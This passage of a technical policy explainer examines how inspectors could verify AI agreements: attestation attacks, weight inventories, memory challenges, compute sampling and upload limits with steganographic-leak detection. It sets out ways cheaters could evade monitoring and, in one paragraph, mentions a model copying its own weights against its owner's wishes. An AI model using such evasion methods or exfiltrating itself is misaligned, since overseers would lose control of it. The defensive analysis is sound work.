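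Intel and AMD don't regard these attacks as failures of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says the company plans no mitigations. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD also declined to release mitigations for Battering RAM. Both companies gave the same answer about DDRop.

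In an earlier response, Intel advises people who rely on its attestation to find out how well the machines are physically protected. It also says some of its newer processors have a memory setting that adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Sakurai thinks a full fix requires changes to the memory-encryption hardware, and that waiting for them is unrealistic as of 2026.

Software flaws are easier to fix. Tom's Hardware describes one in SEV-SNP that let a malicious cloud operator read protected memory and forge reports without touching the hardware, and AMD patched it.

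Future products may resist physical attacks better, but probably not soon or completely enough. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel will concentrate on TDX, which both TEE.fail and DDRop affect. AMD has announced chips with a layer of sensors that detects tampering and prevents the chip from starting, but they are for customers such as defence and financial companies, not for training large models. TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* reports that samples are due in the second half of 2027 and that AMD warns that tamper-resistant doesn't mean tamper-proof.

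### A stolen key and a stolen model

If inspectors learn that someone has extracted a chip's attestation key, they can revoke the key, and key services will then refuse the chip's requests for more secrets. Sakurai's design lets the organisation that manages the machines revoke the key without waiting for the chip maker.

Plaintext weights work without a key, so inspectors can't disable a leaked file by revoking a key or re-encrypting the official copy. A thief needs a chip key only once, to obtain the weights. The owner therefore has to succeed with only one server on one day, while the verifier has to prevent every attempt for as long as the model is worth stealing.

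Revocation also depends on noticing the theft. TEE.fail reports taking some of its keys from machines that Intel's and AMD's systems still classed as trustworthy. A report signed with such a key looks normal, so it gives inspectors no reason to suspect that chip.

If each model version has its own key, revoking a chip whose key was stolen can still protect later versions. Suppose a developer produces a new version every month, and inspectors discover a stolen chip key after three months. The thief may have three versions, but the revoked chip won't receive the fourth. The hidden copies will gradually fall behind newer versions, though their owner can slow this by training them further.

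The film industry has had the same experience. Programmers broke the encryption on DVDs in 1999, and the industry couldn't replace it without making millions of players useless. So Blu-ray's designers made it possible to revoke the keys in individual players and playback programs. In 2007, after people extracted keys from playback software, the industry revoked those keys, and new discs no longer worked with the old versions of the software. But the films people had already decrypted stayed in circulation.

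Weights are easier to protect than films in one respect. Millions of people could study a DVD player at home, and once one of them broke the encryption, everyone could use the method. Far fewer organisations would have chips approved for a frontier model, and inspectors could watch the buildings that contain them. However, the likely attackers are states, which have much larger budgets than film pirates.

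### Guarding the machines

Since cheap attacks require access to the server, one response is to approve only servers in well-guarded places, but ordinary attestation doesn't show who controls a machine. Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each CPU it manages. A key service would check the usual attestation report, then check that the CPU's identifier matches one of these certificates. An attacker who extracted a key from a server bought elsewhere would fail the second check, because the manufacturer's certificates tie that key to a CPU the organisation hasn't certified.

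In Sakurai's tests, this check added only about five milliseconds to verification on Intel's systems. The design also supports AMD and Arm CPUs, although the Arm test used simulated hardware because no production hardware was available. AMD and Intel have similar schemes for their own products. An agreement would also need a way to list the GPUs.

Sakurai assumes that attackers can't reach the organisation's own machines. Under an agreement, the organisation that manages the machines is the one being checked, so the verifier would have to sign the certificates or share control over the certificates. The verifier would also have to make sure that nobody moved or opened a server after certification.

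*A system overview* describes what such guarding might involve. Inspectors would continuously monitor who entered the data centre, which devices they handled, and the perimeter. Sensors would check for suspicious radio or acoustic signals, which could carry data out. Inspectors would examine seals and other components at random. The guards might come from different backgrounds and watch one another, since either side could try to recruit them.

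So even with encryption, which was supposed to make hidden copies harmless, inspectors are needed at every site where the model runs. Encryption still makes their job easier, because anyone with administrative access could otherwise copy the weights using ordinary software. To steal encrypted weights, a thief has to tamper with a server or exploit a flaw, and guards are more likely to notice someone opening a server than someone copying a file.

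Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that treaties should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, because no hardware can be expected to prevent it completely. Nuclear inspectors follow a similar principle when they seal containers. This is less reassuring for weights than for plutonium, because inspectors who find a broken seal on a container can search for missing plutonium and may recover it. By the time they find a broken seal on a server, the weights may already have been taken, and nobody can recover every copy.

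The seal could still deter theft. *A system overview* uses a standard result from cryptography: a party that wants to stay undetected won't cheat if *p* × *C* > *G*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *C* is the penalty for getting caught and *G* is the gain from cheating. If the penalty were ten times what the model is worth, a detection chance above 10% would be enough. This is encouraging if states value the agreement highly, but much less so if a state believes a secret research workforce would give it a decisive lead, because *G* could then exceed any penalty.

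A broken seal or a mismatched hash also doesn't prove intent. *A system overview* warns that a state could blame a malfunction, and that treating every malfunction as a violation would quickly destroy the agreement. The parties would need to agree beforehand on how to investigate such incidents.

### Open chip designs

Publishing a chip's design would let rival states check it for back doors. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, the small part of a chip that stores its identity and measures the software it starts. Gloria Z notes that products such as Chromebooks already use open designs. EE World's *Side-channel protection meets open-source silicon trust* describes Caliptra as a common approach to identity and attestation for chips from different manufacturers, including CPUs and GPUs. It adds that publishing a specification doesn't get a chip certified or into production.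 Rambus now sells additional components to help chip designers with certification and production.

Ansari reports that FlexHEG's designers recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for its guarantee processor. A single processor in a secure enclosure is easier to protect, but an attacker who defeats it controls everything. A competing proposal would scatter about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip. Each would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker would have to disable many circuits, but the circuits would have no enclosure to protect them.

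Open designs alone would not solve the memory problem. If the root of trust kept the attestation key inside its own circuits, an attack on the server's main memory might no longer expose that key, but the weights would still pass through main memory on their way to the GPUs. The parties would also have to decide who certifies the keys. They could require certificates from several authorities in different countries, so that no single authority could vouch for a fake chip. Gloria Z suggests spreading trust over more keys in this way, but this wouldn't help if someone extracted a key from a genuine chip.

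*A system overview* describes checking that factories have built the published design as a problem still unsolved for advanced chips, and Gloria Z says manufacturing remains opaque. Ansari also cites an estimate that leading manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that measure and limit their own use, and that enough of them would enter service only after another four years, for a total of five and a half to eight years.

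### Doing without a trusted chip

In *A system overview*, Cankaya tries to avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. Each side would rely only on processors it had designed and made itself. The system would work with existing AI chips, and Cankaya hopes to deploy it in weeks or months at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

The evidence comes from network taps, simple devices that copy the traffic between servers. The taps hash the traffic and send the hashes to the verifier, while the inspected party keeps the data. The verifier later picks a random sample of the hashes to check, as in other schemes that re-run a sample. Machines from both sides then repeat the calculations in a sealed room and compare results. Only an answer in an agreed format leaves the room.

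Cankaya would build the taps using several devices from different suppliers and have them check one another. An attacker would then have to make every device produce the same false hash. If the attacker had a 10% chance of controlling each of three devices, and those chances were independent, it would have a 0.1% chance of controlling all three. The chances probably wouldn't be fully independent, since a flaw in shared software or a bribed guard could affect several devices at once.

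Adding devices, however, weakens secrecy, because any one of them might leak the weights. With the same 10% chance of compromise for each, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 27%. Cankaya therefore wants simple taps whose output both sides can control, and evaluation computers with no outside connection that wipe their memory after use. Both sides would have to inspect the cables and other basic parts that control what leaves the room, but those are much easier to examine than a modern processor.

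The design lets inspectors check what happens on declared machines without trusting Intel, AMD or Nvidia, but it doesn't make a copied model unusable elsewhere. Cankaya specifies that confidential data must not leave the monitored facility, even when encrypted, because anyone who obtains the key can turn an encrypted copy into a working one. The inspectors would therefore have to know where the weights are stored and watch every route by which they could leave.

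## How could inspectors audit where weights are stored and loaded?

An audit of weights would start with an inventory of every device that holds them. For each device, the inspected party would list the serial number and location, the model's root in the weight register, whether the weights are encrypted, who is responsible for the device, and when the copy was made or deleted. Inspectors would then visit the sites and check a random selection of devices against the inventory. The selection should include devices that supposedly hold no weights, because an unlisted copy would be on one of those.

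An inventory of every stored copy would be long. A site running Mistral Large 4 on 520 GB300s, with four chips per copy, has 130 copies in its chips' memory, and each server may keep another on disk to restart quickly. Training adds many more. A developer that saved the full state of a 60-day run once a day, at up to 16.8 terabytes each time, would end up with about a petabyte of checkpoints. Large storage systems also split files across many drives and duplicate the pieces in case a drive fails. An inspector who examined one drive might find only a fragment of a model, so the inventory has to show which drives hold parts of the same model.

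Some copies are in less obvious places. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that AI developers sometimes still store weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expects this to become less common. An automatic backup of such a laptop could copy the weights to another building without anyone intending it.

### Comparing records

The inspected party writes the inventory, so inspectors need other records to check it against. One such record is an access log, which shows who copied, moved or decrypted weights. Each entry can include the hash of the previous entry, and the party can send the latest hash to the verifier every hour. If the party later rewrites an old entry, all the later hashes change and no longer match the ones the verifier already has. The party can still fail to log an event in the first place, and inspectors can only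 find that omission through evidence outside the log.

Key-release records can reveal some omissions. If the weights are encrypted, a server needs the key each time it starts. If five of the site's 130 groups of chips restart one day, the key service should record five releases. A sixth might mean that one group restarted twice, or that an undeclared machine obtained the key. A group running the model with no matching release would be more worrying, because it must have got the key or the unencrypted weights some other way.

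| Record | What inspectors compare it with | What a mismatch could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Randomly chosen devices | An unlisted copy |
| Access log | Traffic records and the storage system's own counts of data read | Someone copied weights without logging it |
| Key releases | Running servers and their restart times | An undeclared machine has the key |
| Backup schedule | Tapes and drives in storage | A backup is missing, or contains weights nobody listed |
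| Drive purchases | Drives in use, in storage and destroyed | A missing drive may hold a copy |

Inspectors can count drives much as they count plutonium, but they can't count files that way. If a site has bought 10,000 drives, uses 9,400, stores 380 and has shredded 200, then 20 are missing. Staff should shred failed drives on site while inspectors watch, because a laboratory may be able to read a drive that no longer works in a server. Anyone can buy another drive in a shop, so the count covers only the drives the party declared on arrival.

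Inspectors would also have to search whatever leaves the site. The 610 GB version of Mistral Large 4 fits on a one-terabyte memory card the size of a fingernail, and copying it there at 100 megabytes a second would take about an hour and 40 minutes. It wouldn't help much for inspectors to read the card, because encrypted weights look like any other encrypted file. A simpler rule would bar anything containing storage from leaving intact, including servers, network switches and phones. Inspectors would even need to check cables. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

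### Existing rules on recording and reporting weights

The European Union already has a rule that resembles such an inventory. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how developers of general-purpose AI can comply with the EU's AI Act. For unreleased models, companies that sign it agree to:

- keep a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where they store weights
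- control access to those devices, with alerts if anyone copies weights to an unmanaged device
- encrypt weights in transit and in storage, as appropriate, and decrypt them only for legitimate use
- check at least every six months which people and software have access
- regularly inspect data centres for unauthorised people and devices.

An arms-control inspector would want much the same list, but the companies do all this themselves, and the registry is internal. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as voluntary. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

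Companies must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. The Code defines exfiltration as access or transfer from secure storage by the model itself or by an unauthorised actor, so a copy authorised by the company's management doesn't count. The duty would reveal many thefts, but it wouldn't require a company to report deliberately sending its own model to a hidden building.

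The United States briefly had its own reporting requirement. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models, initially those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to report who owned and possessed the weights and how they protected them from physical theft and hacking, but they did not have to list the copies or the devices that held them. In September 2024 the department proposed collecting the reports every quarter, but it had not finalised that rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

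RAND's five security levels are non-binding guidance for companies. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and asked experts how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-resourced state operations. It then assigned each defence to the lowest level at which attackers could plausibly use the method it guards against. A company at level 3 should be able to withstand cybercrime groups and insiders, while one at level 5 should be able to withstand a state that has made it a priority target.

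One of RAND's 38 methods of attack is to find an additional, less secure copy of the data. That gives companies a selfish reason to keep an inventory, since they can't protect a copy they don't know about. But most of RAND's analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign country stealing weights in secret. RAND warns that companies will find security significantly harder in countries whose intelligence services operate against organisations on their own soil. Under an agreement, the state itself may want the copy, and it can order a company to hand it over.

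A later RAND report extends the levels to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. Companies can gather weights in a few secure places, but insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An inventory of weights would not stop a hidden site from using these insights.

### How armed forces account for keys

For decades, armed forces have audited secrets that anyone with access can copy. The US military gives many of its encryption keys serial numbers, and a named custodian signs for them. Custodians regularly count what they hold, report transfers to a central office, and destroy expired keys in front of a witness. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone handles a top-secret key.

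The system failed to catch John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist who began selling keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. He photographed the key lists and put them back, so nothing was missing at the next count. He continued for about 17 years, later through people he recruited, and at times he was the custodian himself. The FBI arrested him in 1985 after a tip from his former wife.

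Weight inventories have the same weakness, but armed forces can limit the damage from a stolen key by changing keys often. Many keys last only a day, so a thief has to keep stealing new ones and risks getting caught each time. A stolen key still decrypts any messages the thief recorded while the key was in use, but not later ones. Model weights don't expire, so a copy of Mistral Large 4 will work as well in two years as it does today, although by then it may be far behind newer models.

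The military also wants to catch its own traitors, but its central office and the custodian's commanders are on the same side. A verifier has to consider that the custodian's commanders may have ordered the copying, so a two-person rule would help only if one of the two people worked for the verifier.

### Proving possession and proving absence

A party can prove fairly easily that it holds a file. The verifier picks random blocks of a registered model and sends a fresh random number. The party hashes the blocks together with the number and returns the result, which a trusted machine with access to the weights can check. If 1% of the blocks were missing, a test of 460 random blocks would have a 99% chance of including at least one missing block (1 − 0.99^460).

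No similar test can prove that a party has no other copy. A party with a copy on a hidden drive can give exactly the same answers as a party without one, because it can ignore the drive. More questions or better cryptography wouldn't change this, so the verifier has to examine or control the places where a copy might be.

A proof of erasure shows that a device no longer holds its earlier data, and it works on one device at a time. The verifier fills the device with random data, which nobody can compress, and then asks for randomly chosen parts of it. If the device holds 1,000 GB and can return any part of 1,000 GB of new data, it has no room for anything it stored before. *A system overview* estimates that filling the working memory of a group of connected servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their solid-state drives would take hours.

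This works only if the verifier knows how much the device can hold and has cut it off from other machines. Otherwise the device could store the random data elsewhere and fetch it when asked. Solid-state drives are a particular problem because manufacturers include spare memory, commonly at least 7% extra, to replace cells that wear out. On a server with 30 terabytes of drives, that would be 2.1 terabytes, enough for two 8-bit copies of Mistral Large 4. Ordinary software can't reach the spare memory, but a state might be able to change the drive's firmware to allow it.

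Even a perfect proof of erasure covers only the memory tested. A party could copy the weights to a drive, take it off site, and then let inspectors wipe every machine in the data centre.

### Unreported work on declared chips

Inspectors also need to know what the declared machines are running. As Gloria Z warned, an attestation report doesn't show whether a second virtual machine is running on the same hardware, and an operator who used one to hide 100 of 10,000 GPUs could reach the draft treaty's strict training threshold in about 100 days.

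That example concerns training, but the 100 hidden chips could do more by running a finished model. If they were H100s, they could run six copies of Mistral Large 4 at 16 chips per copy, enough for about 134 agents. If they were GB300s, they could run 25 copies, enough for 5,750 agents, which is almost a fifth as many as Anthropic reported using in August 2026. A 1% gap therefore looks much more serious under an agreement that restricts research agents than under one that restricts only training.

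Instead of setting aside particular chips, the operator could shut down the declared virtual machine on every server for 14.4 minutes a day, which is also 1% of the time, and run another one. Reloading the weights would take up some of that time. Attestation requests at random moments could expose this, because the declared virtual machine couldn't answer while it was off. However, a server could also miss a request because it had crashed or restarted for innocent reasons.

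Small gaps also add up across sites. If inspectors accepted 1% of unexplained activity at each of 20 data centres with 10,000 GPUs, a party could hide work equivalent to that of 2,000 GPUs. For this reason, Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for each part of the system to leave a margin.

### Memory challenges

A memory challenge is a timed question about what a machine has in its memory. The verifier asks for a result that the machine can compute only from certain parts of the weights, and allows too little time to fetch them from elsewhere. According to *A system overview*, a server reads its own main memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds. Getting data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds, even on a fast network, and reading from a very fast solid-state drive takes about 3,000 or more.

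In a well-tuned system, the difference in response time between the server's own memory and another server's is about ten times the random variation. But the measuring device has to be close to the server, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a timing test can tell one server's memory from another's over a network. A dishonest operator could also recompute the data when needed, pass the question to another machine or disable the checker.

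If the test works, it can rule out hidden models that are too large for the remaining memory. With the 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4 loaded, eight B200s have 486 GB left, which is too little for the 610 GB version but enough for any of the 2-bit versions, which take up 302 to 378 GB. Inspectors could fill the remaining space with random data, but the model uses that space to answer requests, so they would have to interrupt service.

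Memory challenges also can't detect misuse of the declared model itself. An operator could run forbidden research agents on the copy already in memory, and the server would pass every challenge because it would hold exactly the weights it should. To find this kind of violation, inspectors have to check what the chips are computing.

### Accounting for chip time

For compute accounting, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that operators keep a registry of their chips' activities and that the verifier re-run some of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. Re-running the work shows whether the declared calculation produced the declared output, and whether it involved enough computation to have kept the chips busy for as long as the operator claimed.

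Inspectors can check the total against other measurements. Gloria Z suggests monitoring power and network traffic, or reading chips' internal activity counters. These counters can leak secrets, because the number of operations sometimes depends on the data. If inspectors combine several measurements with random memory challenges, an operator would have to falsify all the results consistently to deceive them.

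Power measurements alone are probably too crude to reveal a 1% gap. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts at full power, so 100 hidden chips would draw 70 kilowatts. If inspectors could predict the power needed for the declared work to within 3%, their prediction could be off by 210 kilowatts, the power of 300 chips. An operator could also declare some chips idle while running them at low power.

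Re-running work is more precise, but one commenter on *A system overview* argues that it would be much more burdensome than the draft implies. Operators would have to control every program and library that affects the results, and an update to any one could prevent an exact match. If that made monitored machines slow or inconvenient, companies would want to move even legitimate work elsewhere. Cankaya replies that common inference programs already give identical results under fixed conditions, and his own tests support this. The commenter accepts this for inference but still considers training much harder.

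### Sampling and deterrence

Inspectors don't have to check everything. The number of random checks they need depends on the share of false records they want to detect, and hardly at all on the total number of records. Cankaya gives these figures, which assume that a check always recognises a false record:

| Random checks | Chance of finding at least one if 1% are false | Chance if 0.1% are false |
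|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% |

Inspectors would do better to pick a random server and a random minute, and require the operator to account for everything the server did then, than to sample log entries, which can't include work that nobody logged. If the operator hides 1% of its chip time, 300 such checks have a 95% chance of including some of it. If inspectors recognise only one false record in ten, they need about ten times as many checks.

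Cankaya calculates how many extra GPUs would be needed to produce zero-knowledge proofs for a group of 200,000 GPUs that answers 17 billion requests a day. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the operator could use 100 more GPUs to prove about 11,000 answers daily. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules, after checking only one in 1.6 million. For a model 100 times larger, he estimates the same assurance would take about 1,000 GPUs.

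That is impressive coverage, but 0.028% of such a large group is still the work of 56 chips, which could run 3,220 agents if they were GB300s. A fixed percentage allows more hidden work as data centres grow, so inspectors would have to do more checks to keep the number of hidden agents the same.

Sampling can still deter a party that needs to stay undetected, because continued cheating gives inspectors repeated chances to catch it. With a 5% chance of detection each day, a party that cheats for 60 days has a 95% chance of being caught. It also has to defeat every detection method each time. Cankaya therefore recommends combining several imperfect methods until the expected penalty outweighs the gain from cheating.

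Copying weights is much harder to deter than misusing declared chips. Someone can copy a model in an afternoon, and if inspectors miss it, there may be no second attempt to catch. Deterrence may also fail if the model copies its own weights. Another commenter on the draft notes that Cankaya's argument assumes an adversary who cares about the consequences of getting caught, which may not be true of an AI system acting against its owner's wishes. The EU's Code includes AI models in its definition of insider threats, along with senior managers and disgruntled employees.

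### Why sampling can't find an undeclared site

If a party does all its cheating in an undeclared building, none of the records at its declared sites are false. The chance of finding a false record in *n* checks is then 1 − (1 − 0)^*n* = 0, so inspectors would find no violation even if they checked every server, drive and log entry at those sites.

Baker and colleagues explain that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheater will choose the violation inspectors are least likely to detect. Suppose the system has a 95% chance of detecting misuse of declared chips but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden site. The cheater will use the hidden site, so the system has about a 10% chance of catching them, and raising the 95% to 99% would not change that.

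A commenter on *A system overview* similarly objects that the scheme needs a chip-tracking method that both sides trust. Cankaya agrees that undeclared data centres are a very important problem, but treats them as outside the scope of his design and expects the solutions to be more political than technical. Audits of declared sites would at least deprive cheaters of the easiest option, which is using chips they already have in a working data centre. They would instead have to hide chips, power them and get the weights to them.

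### Telling mistakes from cheating

An audit of this size would produce many discrepancies even if everyone were honest. Staff mistype serial numbers, drives fail, and faulty memory changes bits. *A system overview* distinguishes three kinds of failed check. If an operator can't supply data matching a hash it committed to, it has failed outright. If it supplies the data but the calculation gives a different result from the one declared, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault. If the two sides' machines produce different results from each other, they release nothing and the mismatch needs investigating.

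The parties would first have to test the system to learn how often honest operators fail checks. Suppose inspectors make 3,000 checks a day and innocent faults cause 0.1% of them to fail, or three a day on average. A cheater who falsified 0.05% of records would add one or two failures a day, which could easily go unnoticed on any one day. But after 100 days there would be about 450 failures instead of 300, far more than chance would explain. The cheater's best response would be to run badly maintained machines during the test period so that a high failure rate looked normal.

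Commenters on the draft also expect false alarms from the AI systems that would judge whether work is permitted. A cheater could stay within the normal rate of these alarms while the verifier gets used to ignoring them. A dishonest verifier could also use deliberate equipment failures to leak secret information, one bit each time the equipment either fails or works. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree on how many failures to allow before they investigate.

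Baker and colleagues list responses to ambiguous findings in order of severity. The verifier could ask for clarification, carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive checks in a limited area, require a temporary shutdown of some chips, or impose partial penalties. For the 20 missing drives, inspectors might ask for the purchase and repair records, search the storerooms, and interview the technicians. They might then ask to examine the servers that last contained the drives. A shutdown would be hard to justify for a clerical error, but more reasonable if all 20 drives had come from servers that held plain weights.

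Investigators would also have to decide who was responsible. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations that they could reasonably be expected to discover before an international inspector does. If a government promptly reports that one of its companies has lost a drive, the company looks more suspicious than the government. If the government stays silent, both look suspicious. A government that had ordered the copying could exploit this by reporting the loss and blaming an employee.

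If inspectors find missing drives in a storeroom, they can explain the inventory error and check that the drives still hold the right data. But they can't answer the main question, whether someone copied the weights while the drives were missing.

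## Can weights be kept from leaving a monitored data centre?

If inspectors can't tell whether anyone copied a missing drive, it would be better to stop the weights from leaving the site. One way to do this on a network is an egress limit, which caps how much data may leave a building or server in a given time. A model's weights are much larger than the text it writes, so a low cap could make the weights slow to steal while still letting the service answer its users. Greenblatt (2024), in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, argues that such a cap might hold even if an attacker had completely taken over the servers, and that it would be relatively simple to enforce.

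### How long a terabyte takes to leave

The delay is the file size divided by the rate. Network rates are in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so a terabyte (roughly the size of the 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4) is 8 trillion bits.

| Rate | Data allowed per day | Time to send 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits a second | 1,080 TB | 80 seconds |
| 1 gigabit a second | 10.8 TB | 2.2 hours |
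| 100 megabits a second | 1.08 TB | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 108 GB | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 10.8 GB | 93 days |
| 100 kilobits a second | 1.08 GB | 2.5 years |

At a limit of 1 megabit a second, the weights would take three months to leave. If each token takes up two bytes, that limit allows 5.4 billion tokens a day, about what 2,000 agents could write at 30 tokens a second. Agents working on their owner's projects don't need to send most of that text out of the data centre, so a limit this low could suit a research site. However, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) warn in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that attackers could compress the weights enough to cut the time from months to days, so estimates based on the full file size are too optimistic.

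*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes a public service that runs a 1-terabyte model and sends out a terabyte of text a day. A limit on outgoing data can't be lower than that without cutting off users, so an attacker who took over the whole connection could send the model out in a day.

The terabyte is a rough guess. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a post about later work by the same group, bases it on OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests to many models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. The estimate assumes that each token takes two bytes, that half the tokens are output, and that OpenAI produces four times as much. Those assumptions give 4 terabytes a day, because a trillion tokens is 2,000 GB, not the 500 GB in the post. A commenter estimates that a data centre sends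 out 1 to 10 terabytes a day and that leading models are 1 to 10 terabytes in size. Someone in the discussion below Greenblatt's post also expects the two amounts to be of similar scale. If so, the delay is still about a day.

An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed can use only the spare capacity that the limit leaves for busy periods, because users would complain if the attacker took more. If the limit is 1 terabyte a day and users need 700 GB, the attacker could use the other 300 GB a day to copy the model out in a little over three days. Services that produce video need much higher limits, since a 10-megabyte clip takes up as much space as the text of about 20 novels.

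### Re-running a sample of the responses

Since text has to leave, Rinberg and colleagues try to limit how much else could leave inside it. They describe the problem as a game between an attacker and a warden:

1. A referee picks a string of random bits to stand in for the weights, and a random seed for the model to use when choosing tokens.
2. The attacker's program on the inference server sees both and writes a response.
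3. The warden, who knows the seed, inspects the response. If the warden flags it, the attacker loses.
4. The attacker's accomplice outside reads the response and tries to recover the bits. The attacker wins only if every bit is right.

A warden is secure at level (α, ε) if it flags honest responses with probability at most α and no attacker can beat blind guessing by more than ε. For *n* bits, blind guessing succeeds with probability 2^−*n*. The accomplice also knows the seed in one version of the game but not in the other, where the bits are harder to recover.

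The warden can regenerate the response with the same seed, as a verifier would to check which model wrote a text. About 98% of tokens then have only one plausible value. If the warden would accept *k* different tokens at some position, the attacker can convey at most log₂ *k* bits there, which is zero bits if *k* is 1 and one bit if *k* is 2. The sum over all positions is the most the attacker can convey in the whole response, whatever method they use.

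If 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens, an attacker can hide at most 0.02 bits per token. At two bytes per token, a terabyte of daily text output is 500 billion tokens, which could carry 1.25 GB of hidden data. Exfiltrating a 1-terabyte model would then take 800 days. Rinberg and colleagues describe this model of the problem as very simplified. It also assumes that the accomplice doesn't know the seed and that the attacker has little time to search for responses with more room for hidden data.

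To measure the ceiling, the researchers took 500 prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations and had four open models (3 to 30 billion parameters) write up to 500 tokens in reply to each. They scored every token by how likely ordinary rounding differences were to produce it from the known seed. About 0.1% of correct tokens got the worst possible score, so they added a second test, which classed a low-scoring token as suspicious if it was among the model's eight most likely choices and as dangerous otherwise.

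For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest of the four models, an attacker could leak less than 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, with a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. A terabyte of daily text could then carry at most 5 GB of hidden data, and leaking the 1-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one. Prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens weakened the results slightly. Research agents may use much longer prompts, as the coding agents in the AA-AgentPerf test did.

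Making models' responses more repeatable would lower the ceiling. When Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times, the responses diverged at about 5% of the points where they could have. With a Llama model on their own machines, the figure was 0.2%.

The false-alarm rate of 0.01% applies to each token, so a 500-token response has about a 5% chance of containing at least one false alarm. If inspectors re-ran one in 10,000 of the 500 billion tokens a service sent each day, an honest operator would set off about 5,000 false alarms a day.

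### Combining weak evidence

Rinberg and colleagues leave open how to combine the scores of individual tokens. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) tests the simplest rule, which raises an alarm after one dangerous token. Within 250 responses, it raised a false alarm in at least 98% of honest series, and it missed every attack by a server without the seed.

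Their alternative gathers evidence over many responses. It starts with a score of 1 and, after each response, multiplies it by 1 + λ(*A* − *q*). *A* is 1 if the response contains a certain kind of mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and λ controls how strongly each response affects the score.

Suppose *q* is 10% and λ is 2. A mismatch then multiplies the score by 2.8, and a response without one multiplies it by 0.8. For an honest server, the average multiplier is 1 (0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8), so Ville's inequality limits the chance of its score ever reaching 200 to at most 1 in 200, however long inspectors keep watching. If an attack raises the share of responses with mismatches to 40%, the score will typically pass 200 after about 19 responses. The real method averages seven such scores and allows for errors in estimating *q*,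 which brings the total chance of a false alarm to at most 1%.

In tests on four models, the method caught every attack by a server without the seed, typically after 6 to 14 responses, and raised no false alarms. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, attackers who knew the seed leaked 0.03 bits per token for 250 responses without detection. On Qwen3-32B, the method caught every attack that leaked at a slightly lower rate. It might also catch the slower leaks if it ran for more than 250 responses.

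At 0.03 bits per token, a terabyte of text a day could carry almost 1.9 GB of hidden data daily, so smuggling out a 1-terabyte model would take nearly 18 months. But a 32-byte encryption key would fit in fewer than 9,000 tokens, and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent the theft of small secrets. An egress limit can therefore slow the theft of weights, but it can't protect the key to an encrypted copy that has already left.

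The method also needs a sample of honest traffic to estimate *q*, and a new estimate when the software or the typical prompts change. An operator under inspection would have reason to make that sample as noisy as possible.

### Compressing the text

Compressing users' text would allow a lower limit on outgoing data. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) use identical copies of a small language model to compress text before it leaves and restore it afterwards. Both copies predict each token, so the sender needs to send only what the prediction leaves uncertain. A token to which the model assigns probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with a probability of 50% takes one bit instead of about 17.

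The small model reduced chatbot text to 18% of its original size, or 9% with add-ons trained on particular topics. For some maths and programming problems, asking the large model for a shorter version of its answer reduced the size to between 3% and 4% of the original.

The most extreme method works like the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the data centre drafts an answer and asks the large model inside ten yes-or-no questions about it. The large model's server can work out the questions by running its own copy of the small model, so only ten bits have to leave. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates what each method would do for a 1-terabyte model and a terabyte of daily text:

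| Method | Size after compression | Minimum time to steal the model |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 100% | 1 day |
| Small model | 18% | 5 days |
| Small model with add-ons | 9% | 10 days |
| Brief rewrites | 3–4% | 20 days |
| Ten questions | 0.06–0.4% | 250 days, if it always worked |

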